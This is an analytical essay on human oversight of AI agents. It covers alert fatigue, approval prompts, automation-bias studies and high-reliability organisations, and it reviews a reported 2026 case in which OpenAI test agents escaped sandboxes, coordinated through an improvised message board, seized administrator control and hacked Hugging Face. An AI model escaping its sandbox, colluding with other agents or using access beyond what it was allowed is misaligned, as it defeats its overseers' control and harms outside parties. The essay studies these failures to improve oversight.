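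Suppose a monitor flags nine out of ten harmful actions, and the reviewer recognises six of those alerts as valid but dismisses the other three. Together they stop 60% of the harmful actions, although the monitor detects 90%. A company that publishes only the monitor's detection rate would overstate its protection.

Catching more harmful actions would barely help the reviewer. If the monitor caught all ten instead of nine, the share of alerts that were real would rise only to about 5%. Reducing false alarms would help her more. If the monitor still caught nine but wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless actions instead of 2%, she would receive 29 alerts instead of 209, and almost a third would be real. A monitor usually has to miss more harmful actions to reduce false alarms this much, but the tradeoff can be worthwhile. A reviewer who recognised all seven real alerts among 27 would stop more harm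 than one who recognised six among 209.

If the agent were safer and only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would still raise about 200 alerts, and fewer than one in 200 would be real. There would be less harm to stop, but the reviewer would have even less reason to expect any. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

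Mistakes are even harder to catch among the unflagged actions, where one of about 9,791 is harmful and nothing distinguishes it for the reviewer. Checking them all would defeat the purpose of having a monitor, so it is usually reasonable to trust the monitor when it flags nothing. But a reviewer who does so will always miss the harmful action. These omission errors result partly from how the organisation has divided the work, and a more conscientious reviewer would not prevent them.

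### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Unlike reviewing alerts afterwards, this lets the user stop a harmful action before it happens. However, most requests concern harmless steps, and they interrupt the user's other work. Reviewing 100 requests a day at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. After many uneventful approvals, people may start approving requests without reading them, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

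Users can have a high approval rate even if they read every request. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 99% of them. To measure attention, a developer has to find out what users do with the harmful requests, which barely affect the overall rate. Experience could make users more or less likely to catch these requests, because long-time users know better which commands are dangerous but have also approved many more requests without any bad result.

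Careful reading also doesn't help if the request leaves out what matters. Someone who thought PocketOS's access key only managed web domains would probably have approved its use because, like Bainbridge's operator, they could judge only whether the action looked acceptable. Dobbe cites critics who warn that human oversight can become "rubber stamping" when it gives a harmful system the appearance of control.

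Developers have looked for ways to have agents ask for approval less often. Some let users approve a whole category of commands in advance, such as reading files in one folder. Others run the agent in a sandbox, where it can work without asking. A second model can also examine each action and refer only the doubtful ones to a person.

Fewer prompts should make each one more noticeable, but every alternative to a prompt moves the decision somewhere else. Advance approval requires the user to foresee how the agent might use a permission. A sandbox may turn out to be open, as one did in Anthropic's tests. A second model that reviews the agent's actions makes its own errors, and the people it refers cases to face the same difficulty as any other reviewer. They also know less about the agent's work because they did not follow its earlier steps.

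### Training, reminders and a second person

In another experiment, Skitka tested three kinds of training meant to keep people from trusting a machine too much, with 144 students using the same flight simulator. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they must verify them, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify. Telling students that they must verify had no reliable effect.

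None of the training reduced omission errors. This is understandable because a wrong instruction gives a person something to verify, while noticing an unannounced event requires her to keep checking everything. The trial in Pakistan also suggests that training has limits, since every physician had taken the 20-hour course and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

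Skitka also added "Verify" to every on-screen instruction for half the participants, but it made no difference. This result is discouraging for software that relies on a constant reminder to check the AI's work. Users can't work out which answer is wrong from a warning that appears with every answer.

Adding a second person did not help either. In the same experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test a partner whose only job was to check. But many second reviewers in organisations have other work too, so a company should not assume that a second signature means the work was checked independently.

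### Accountability

Holding people accountable for the result may not make them check an automated system more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in airline-type flight scenarios with pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. An analysis after the experiment found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

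When explaining their decisions, some of the pilots also remembered seeing indications that had not been there. An operator who says after an incident that she checked a display may therefore be honestly mistaken. Investigators need logs of what was on the screen as well as her account, and threatening punishment is unlikely to make her memory more accurate.

### Explanations and second opinions

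Explanations should, in principle, make a model's mistakes easier to spot. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. They worked either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two kinds produced no significant improvement.

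The radiologists may have benefited from better answers as well as better explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But the advantage was not statistically significant when they looked only at cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

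The explanations did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting bad advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed it in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with a plain diagnosis. Radiologists did much worse with the list of possible diagnoses, adopting its first item in 80% of the cases where that item and its explanation were wrong. Doctors routinely use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Perhaps the list gave them the impression that somebody had already considered the alternatives.

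In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations also failed to produce a statistically significant improvement in clinicians' accuracy when the AI model was deliberately biased. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right in 61.7% of cases when they saw the model's predictions and in 63.9% when they also saw an explanation. An explanation from a faulty model can repeat the fault, and the clinician still needs independent knowledge to recognise it.

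Information from outside the model seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation by three language models from different families, shown as a number and a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

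Unlike a permanent "Verify", the traffic light directs attention to particular cases. The trial did not separate the light's benefit from that of the general accuracy figure. Physicians might also come to trust a green light without looking further, which would make an error shared by all the rating models especially hard to catch. The trial covered only a single session, so it could not test whether this happens over months of use, or whether physicians gradually lose the ability to judge cases themselves.

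### Rotation, practice and planted cases

The half-hour limit on attention is a good reason to rotate people who watch displays or review long queues of alerts. But a new reviewer needs time to understand what an agent has been doing, and Bainbridge's operators took up to half an hour to get a feel for a plant. Very frequent rotation could replace a tired reviewer with one who lacks context. Short shifts make more sense for alerts that a person can judge separately than for supervising one long task, where overlapping shifts would help.

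Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, by practising on a simulator. An engineering team could similarly handle some incidents without agents. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as responses to known ones. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

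An organisation can also add planted cases (harmful actions it has prepared itself) to the reviewer's queue. In the earlier example, 20 planted cases would raise the share of alerts that deserve action from 4% to about 13%. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing how often a computer fails, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people still made the decisions themselves and performed worse with a computer's help, because checking the computer added to their work.

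Her warning applies less directly to planted alerts, which need not change how often the agent or the monitor actually fails. They still take up reviewers' time, and reviewers may learn to recognise them if they look artificial. Even if planted alerts don't make reviewers more attentive, they let an organisation measure how many harmful actions its reviewers dismiss. This is hard to measure with real alerts, because a valid alert that a reviewer wrongly dismisses looks the same in the records as a false alarm.

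## Why are early warnings not acted on?

An organisation may carry on as before even when someone recognises a valid alert. Investigators of large accidents often find that somebody had seen the danger weeks or years earlier. The sociologists Barry Turner and Diane Vaughan each explained this without assuming that people were lazy or dishonest. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, staff came across the agents' activity three times, so the case is a test of both explanations.

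### Warnings that fit no accepted picture

For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner studied 84 official British reports on accidents and disasters. He concluded that disasters have an incubation period, during which warning signs accumulate. People overlook these signs or explain them away because they contradict accepted beliefs about the dangers. Once something happens that nobody can explain away, the earlier signs seem to form a pattern.

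In 1966 a heap of waste from a coal mine slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the heaps above the school. But in the coal industry, safety meant preventing accidents underground, and the Board had no policy for its waste heaps.

Turner found that warning signs are often scattered among several groups, so nobody has enough of them to see the pattern. He also described decoy problems. A well-defined problem that people know how to solve can distract them from a vaguer, more dangerous one, and once they have solved it, they feel they have dealt with the danger. All his reports concerned accidents, so we can't tell from them how often similar signs accumulate without a disaster.

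### How a departure becomes normal

Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which seven astronauts died on 28 January 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on that cold morning a seal failed. The original design was meant to keep hot gas from ever reaching the rings, but from 1981 engineers found scorched rings after otherwise successful flights. They investigated, concluded that the damage was within a safety margin and that a backup ring would hold, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. When worse damage appeared, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

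Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way a departure from the rules or the design comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has yet followed. She argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had documented the risks they accepted. Enforcing the rules more strictly would therefore have changed little.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. The coldest earlier launch had produced some of the worst leakage, but a launch on a warm day had also damaged rings, so the engineers could not prove that cold was the cause. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. After years of successful flights with damaged rings, the people who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe.

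Scattered knowledge also played a part. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people in the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the weakness, but the organisation failed to combine what they knew.

### What OpenAI staff saw in May

OpenAI described its own incident in a technical report published on 26 August 2026. The company had been using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, without the safeguards in its released products. The agents got out of the sandboxes through flaws in a shared internal service that supplied software, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

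By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet when they were not supposed to and had begun leaving one another messages on the shared service. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed the internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, and it is unclear whether the team could have stopped the training itself.

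Stopping would have caused some delay and wasted computing time, although OpenAI gives no figure. Continuing had a drawback that was harder to see. The research model that later did most of the hacking was in training while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI found afterwards that some of its training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels and for probing systems outside their task.

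Senior executives had received a more general warning. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story, describes emails that two employees sent months before the break-in. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

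### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

Those responding to the alert may not have known how far the agents had got. OpenAI later found that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, but it reports no sign that responders discovered this until 5 July. The alert also came from a test in which models were supposed to attack computers, so, as in Anthropic's tests, it was hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

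It is also unclear who could have stopped the test. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised", which may mean that someone else made the decision or that nobody questioned the advice. The company has since promised to clarify who may pause work in such cases, so this was probably unclear in June too.

Stopping would have interrupted a test that OpenAI could have repeated. At least one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so pausing its tests need not have delayed a product. But the on-call staff would have had to justify a small but certain disruption by pointing to a harm that nobody had yet seen.

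### Repair and restart in July

The agents then used the shared service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other changes, which showed that agents had gained administrator control. Responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running less than six hours after opening the incident. On 6 July the company reported the flaw to the software's manufacturer. The new restrictions appeared to work, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

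According to OpenAI, the message board's existence and the significance of its messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet another team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Either nobody passed this on, or the leaders did not grasp why it mattered. The leaders could therefore treat the compromise as a fault in one piece of software, which their staff had repaired, without asking why agents working on separate tasks were cooperating.

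Somebody allowed the tests to resume after 5 July and so had the authority to keep them closed, but OpenAI does not say who. A longer halt would have delayed the company's measurements of what its models could do, but it would have been much shorter than the interruptions that followed the break-in. OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, in late August the company was still pausing some model work and had delayed the release of its next model.

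The repair held for just under two days. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July (the afternoon of 7 July in California), agents reached the internet again. They later used another flaw that OpenAI did not know about. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

### The week after the break-in

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked by what it called an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there yet suspected its own agents.

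A monitoring tool flagged further suspicious activity on 19 July. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI stopped the tests later that day.

In May, June and early July, somebody at OpenAI had seen a warning and could have raised it further. But from 8 to 19 July, apparently no one at the company both knew what the agents were doing and could stop them. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that models in tests ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Better monitoring could have helped, and OpenAI has since expanded it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded activity and found that its new system would have alerted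 staff more than 30 hours before the break-in. However, when a monitor raised an alert on 27 June, the test continued.

### Turner's theory and the case

Much of the case fits Turner's account. About two months passed between the first message on the board, on 12 May, and the break-in. The evidence was scattered. One team saw forbidden internet access, on-call staff saw the message board in use, and the leaders saw a damaged service. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incidents. A security responder might see messages between test agents as a curiosity as long as no confidential data leaves the company, while a researcher who studies model behaviour might recognise that the agents had learned to cooperate without permission.

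The July outage resembles a decoy problem. Staff knew how to restore the service and close the flaw, and they did both quickly. They were also right to report the flaw to the manufacturer. But none of this addressed the agents' tendency to look for another way out.

Turner's theory explains the alert of 27 June less well, because the staff noticed the activity, investigated it and described much of it correctly before advising that the test could continue. Turner did allow for signs that people notice but misunderstand, although this makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any ignored warning can count as misunderstood. OpenAI's agents also differed from a waste heap, which grows more dangerous as people add to it but does not learn. The agents shared what they found while they were being trained, which left less time for an organisation to recognise the pattern.

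### Vaughan's theory and the case

According to The Decoder, an OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. Normalisation of deviance could begin this way, with staff coming to see escapes as routine faults after several have ended in repairs instead of disaster.

California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not confirmed attacks. Staff may have discovered many of them only in later reviews, but if they knew of many harmless escapes by June, they had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless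 too.

But Vaughan described a group that examined the same fault for years and repeatedly revised its own standard. At OpenAI, less than seven weeks separated the sighting in May from the break-in, and different people handled the warnings. Nothing published shows that the on-call staff in June knew what the team had seen in May, and people cannot get used to events they have never heard of. The response on 5 July fits Vaughan's account even less well, because staff did not treat the compromise as acceptable. They shut the service down, but mistakenly believed that they had solved the problem.

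The executives' reported reply to the two employees also differs from what Vaughan found at NASA. She argued that schedule pressure had shaped what people there regarded as safe, so they did not see themselves as trading safety for speed. If the Times reported the emails accurately, OpenAI's executives heard a specific concern about monitoring and gave the schedule as the reason to go ahead, which looks more like an open choice than gradual habituation.

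The remedy depends on which explanation best fits 27 June, and only the on-call staff's reasoning could show that. If they had seen similar escapes end harmlessly, the company needs limits that nobody can relax during a shift. If they thought such activity was a normal part of a hacking test, they needed a clear description of what the agents were allowed to do. They may also have believed they had no right to interrupt another team's research, in which case neither remedy would have helped. All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend, so the staff may have had few colleagues to ask.

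### What hindsight makes clearer

A timeline written after the event puts the important warnings together and leaves out everything else staff had to deal with. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters the company's tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's timeline also includes events that the company appears to have reconstructed later from records, such as the first file that agents left on the shared service, on 20 April.

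Leaders had other warnings to consider. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters report, describes how employees worried for years that too many people could read internal documents and that secrets might leak. An executive ranking the company's security risks in the spring could reasonably have put theft by a spy above an escape by a test agent.

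Headlines can hide this problem by treating a company as one person. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew of the internet access as far back as late May. A team knew, but neither that fact nor the company's legal responsibility establishes whether the people who approved the restart on 7 July also knew.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The claim is too strong if it means that staff should have predicted a break-in at Hugging Face, but it is much more plausible that they should have expected agents to reach the internet again, because agents had already done so in May. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI calls the lawsuit unfair, saying it singles out one company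 for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

The later decision is harder to excuse than the earlier one. On 27 June the staff had an ambiguous alert from a test designed to produce attacks. By 7 July they knew that agents had taken over an internal system, but the staff still let similar tests resume with access to a rebuilt version of it. OpenAI could not have fixed the flaw before anyone found it, but it could have kept the agents away from the service until it understood what they had been doing, as it did after 20 July.

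Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. Other agents could have found a way out in a later test, and the research model had already spent weeks training with access to the message board. A pause would have helped mainly by giving staff time to connect the alert with what the team had seen in May.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that people acted in good faith and judged as well as they could with the information they had. That is a sensible starting point for the on-call staff, but it doesn't settle whether the executives who set the schedule and decided how much to monitor judged the risk well.

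### What OpenAI's report leaves out

Journalists and commentators have criticised the report for its omissions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report leaves out the instructions given to the agents and the real examples of their messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. It also contains no code, unlike Hugging Face's postmortem. She also concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

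The report also gives none of the employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, and this omission matters more for understanding their decisions. Readers learn that on-call staff thought the test could continue, but not what they believed was happening, whom they consulted or whether they considered stopping it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

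The independent investigation does not fill this gap. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis concentrates on the agents. The team's discovery in May, the advice of 27 June and the repair of 5 July all came before that period, so the most detailed public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

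## What do high-reliability organisations do?

Turner and Vaughan traced the causes of disasters. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that could easily have had a disaster but hadn't. They came to use the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. People who work in them often have to decide whether to interrupt valuable work because of an ambiguous sign, as OpenAI's on-call staff had to on 27 June.

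### The Berkeley field studies

The political scientists Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the project with the organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts. The sociologist Charles Perrow had recently argued that accidents are inevitable in sufficiently complex and tightly connected systems, and the Berkeley group looked for organisations that seemed to be exceptions. They chose to study the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

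Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first because the researchers did not know enough to ask the right questions, so they went to watch instead. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe following two carriers under four captains, from training in California to the South China Sea. At Diablo Canyon, the team observed meetings and shift changes from 1989, interviewed more than 100 people and surveyed about half of the plant's 1,100 employees. La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, report some of the results.

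The carriers surprised the researchers. Many of the crew were around 20 years old, almost all of them moved on within about 40 months, and nobody on board knew every task that flying required. Each ship had a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations without asking a superior if he saw good reason. Officers might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they did not punish him for being wrong and often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

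The group had picked organisations with good records, so it could describe such habits but not prove that they caused the records. Roberts retells an army story, probably untrue, about a gun drill in which one man always stood to the side with his fist out. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the man was holding the horses. She suspects that high-reliability organisations also have habits that no longer serve a purpose.

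### Collective mindfulness

In 1999 Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley project early on, reviewed the case studies with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. They attributed reliability more to how people in these organisations pay attention than to how the organisations are structured. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, gives their definition of mindfulness as "a rich awareness of discriminatory detail" combined with a capacity for action. Discriminatory details are the small differences between a routine situation and a dangerous one that resembles it. Mindfulness is collective when it comes from habits the whole group shares and so does not depend on one unusually alert person.

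The definition requires action as well as awareness. OpenAI's responders noticed an important detail, that test agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the test continued.

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld identified five processes that produce this state. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich later drew on all five in an argument about AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018).

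### Preoccupation with failure

Serious accidents are too rare to learn from, so people in high-reliability organisations study small errors and near misses, which may have the same causes. But a near miss can also reassure people because no harm followed, as happened with the scorched rings on the space shuttle. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a guide from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, recommends treating near misses as a chance to find weaknesses, not as evidence of safety. Even a long period without errors should make people wonder whether they are looking hard enough.

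This works only if people admit their mistakes. The Field Guide mentions a sailor who reported losing a tool that could have wrecked an engine. Every aircraft was grounded as a result, and his superiors commended him. At Diablo Canyon, staff set up about 130 technical review groups a year to find the causes of faults. "If it seems right, we get nervous," they told the researchers. One manager gave government inspectors a list of the plant's four or five most serious problems and invited them to check his solutions. This was also prudent, because the regulator penalised faults more harshly if its own inspectors found them first.

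About 125 employees at the plant worked on inspection, safety and quality, equal to more than 10% of the production workforce. La Porte and Thomas put the cost at $100,000 per position. If that is an annual figure, the total was about $12.5 million, or less than three days' revenue from the two reactors. Staying alert to possible failures may be harder than paying for these positions. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of later work by Weick and Sutcliffe, quotes James Reason's remark that it is hard to stay uneasy about something that has never happened, or that happened long ago to somebody else.

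A team that tests AI models could investigate every run in which an agent reached something it should not have, even if the agent did nothing there. After several months without an incident, the team could try to break out of its own sandbox. Another company's accident led Anthropic to look for escapes, but a team that did this regularly would not have needed that reason. Before a release, the team could also give outside evaluators a list of the tests it trusts least, as the manager at Diablo Canyon did with his inspectors.

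### Reluctance to simplify

People have to ignore most of what they see to get any work done. They sort events into familiar categories, which can hide what was odd about them. High-reliability organisations try to counter this by having people with different training interpret the same event and by holding reviews in which someone argues against the accepted explanation. According to Traficom, people at Diablo Canyon also reminded themselves that they had neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail.

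The plant's management structure made it harder for simple explanations to go unchallenged. Its inspection and review groups reported to at least four levels of management, some on site and others 200 miles away in San Francisco. A manager who wanted to play down a problem would have had to persuade people he did not supervise. Some of the groups competed to find errors the others had missed.

Disagreement takes time and can turn into personal conflict, so, according to Dietterich, these organisations value interpersonal skills as much as technical knowledge when they hire. Groups with overlapping duties can also leave some work that no group covers. Many employees at Diablo Canyon could not tell the inspection groups apart, but each group knew reasonably well which work was its own. In their tests, Anthropic and Irregular were not clear about which of them was responsible for the network.

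Before OpenAI let its tests resume in July, its leaders could have asked a security responder and a researcher who studies model behaviour to write separate explanations of what the agents had done. A second explanation would have been most useful if its author also had the power to delay the restart.

Release decisions also need scrutiny when the test results look good, because people rarely question good news. One reviewer could have the job of arguing that a reassuring result is wrong, perhaps because the model recognised the test or because the grader was too lenient. Ideally, this reviewer would not report to the person responsible for the launch date.

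### Sensitivity to operations

An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable that brings it to a stop. The crew sets four braking engines below deck for the aircraft's weight. If they set an engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear the hook off, and if they set it for one that is too light, the plane can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, and people in two other places repeat the settings aloud. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners react at once to anything that does not fit a normal landing, even though they don't follow every word. Rochlin and colleagues were aboard the USS Enterprise in April 1987 when an aircraft made the ship's 250,000th landing. Those landings had required about a million individual settings, and the ship's records showed no aircraft lost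 because of a setting error.

This is an impressive record, but the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how much of it is due to the listeners catching errors rather than the teams below deck making few.

Skitka found that pairs of students missed as many errors as students working alone. This seems to conflict with the carrier's practice, but its crew had several advantages that the students lacked and that someone watching agents overnight also lacks. The crew knew one another's jobs, and the people who set the engines worked separately. The crew also had little opportunity to drift off, since an aircraft takes off or lands every 48 to 60 seconds, according to PSNet.

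This kind of attention requires people whose only task at a given moment is to watch, and who are trained well enough to understand what they see. Dietterich describes a small group that constantly checks whether known inputs explain what the system is doing. In an AI evaluation, such a group would know which agents were running, which addresses they were supposed to contact and which ones they were actually contacting.

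Nobody can follow many thousands of test runs as closely as a carrier's crew follows a landing. Software can select the unusual runs, but reviewers then begin to tire of its false alarms. A company could also run fewer risky tests at once, which would slow its work. That delay may be the main drawback of this process for an AI developer, and it is a bigger burden than a few extra salaries.

### Commitment to resilience

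High-reliability organisations also practise coping with surprises, because people will miss some errors however carefully they look. At Diablo Canyon, the researchers watched an emergency exercise involving about 600 people from the plant and the surrounding community. It followed a secret script that led from equipment failures to a release of radiation that drifted towards nearby homes. The script had to include some very improbable events to get that far, and the operators were annoyed that they were not allowed to solve the problems too early. The restriction made sense, because if they had stopped the accident at the first fault, they would not have practised dealing with a leak.

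The carriers prepared for surprises by teaching people more than one job. Most officers could take over several tasks in an emergency, and some units worked below full capacity so that they could absorb another unit's work. Rochlin and colleagues even saw a benefit in the constant turnover of staff. Turnover caused confusion and a loss of experience, but newcomers questioned old routines, and most people on board were teaching and learning at the same time.

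Preparation is easy to cut because nothing goes wrong immediately. To save money, the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation for deployment by two weeks, so the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. The crew succeeded, but Rochlin and colleagues saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher and that morale suffered. They also noticed that naval officers were reluctant to admit they weren't ready. Similar reluctance could be dangerous in an AI company with a launch date to meet, or at an outside tester with two or three days to finish an evaluation.

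Written procedures can help people respond quickly, but they cannot cover every surprise. Diablo Canyon had more than 4,500 procedures, and the number was growing by about 10% a year. La Porte and Thomas wondered whether the plant was becoming too rigid to handle the unexpected, but thought perhaps not, because the staff assumed that every procedure might have a flaw.

An AI developer could rehearse its response to an agent's escape from a sandbox. On a Saturday, without warning, a manager would tell the on-call staff that one of the company's agents had entered another firm's systems. The staff would have to find out who could disconnect the agent and withdraw its credentials, and whom to call at the other firm. The exercise should also include the decision to restart. OpenAI's responders made repairs quickly in July and hardly needed practice at them. An exercise that ended with a working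 service would have rehearsed the same mistake. For a released model, staff could practise returning to the previous version while customers are using the new one.

### Deference to expertise

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld first called this process under-specification of structures, because the organisation deliberately leaves open who will make some decisions. Routine decisions follow the hierarchy, but when events speed up, the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Somebody can then act on a warning without first sending it up a chain of command.

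The sailor who stops flight operations is the best-known example, but the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had a similar rule. Staff who monitored radiation were supposed to halt refuelling if they saw a dangerous practice. Each reactor earned about $100,000 an hour in full operation, so a delay could be expensive, and one of them admitted that stopping work was "sometimes pretty sticky". The plant's managers were trying to shorten one refuelling from about 90 days to 70, which would raise annual revenue by about $40 million.

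People who are given authority do not always use it. APSF (2003), a newsletter on safety in anaesthesia, discusses the submarine USS Greeneville, which struck and sank a Japanese training ship in 2001. The sonar operator and another technician did not question their commander's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. APSF (2003) concludes that the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. Staff also need to trust that they won't suffer for raising a mistaken alarm, and one purpose of a just culture is to build that trust.

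The person with the most expertise may not be the one on duty. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had the alert, but the team that had seen the agents' message board in May might have understood it better. Dietterich says that high-reliability organisations circulate descriptions of anomalies widely, instead of sending them along a fixed reporting path, so that somebody with the right knowledge might see them. AI companies may resist this because they worry about leaks. They could limit this risk by circulating a short description of what the agents did, without technical details of the model.

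An evaluation team could let any member stop a run without approval but require several people to agree before it resumes. Stopping usually causes little disruption because the team can repeat the test, while restarting exposes outsiders to any problem the team hasn't understood. Halting a public release is more disruptive, so a company might let one engineer delay it for a day while someone with the relevant expertise examines the concern.

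### Dietterich's argument about AI

Dietterich observes that every AI system is deployed by a human organisation. Powerful technology magnifies that organisation's errors, so in high-risk uses the people and the AI together have to function as a high-reliability organisation, even if the software is dependable.

Dietterich's precedent comes from the US Navy. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a defence system that can operate autonomously. Citing Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), Dietterich reports that the Navy responded by adopting high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers. *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), a later version of his argument, adds that the Navy completely overhauled how it trained Aegis crews.

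Both versions rely on Scharre, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Dietterich also gives no accident figures from before and after the reform. The case therefore only partly supports him. If Scharre is right, the Navy decided that a safer weapon system required changes to its crews, but his account does not show that those changes prevented another accident.

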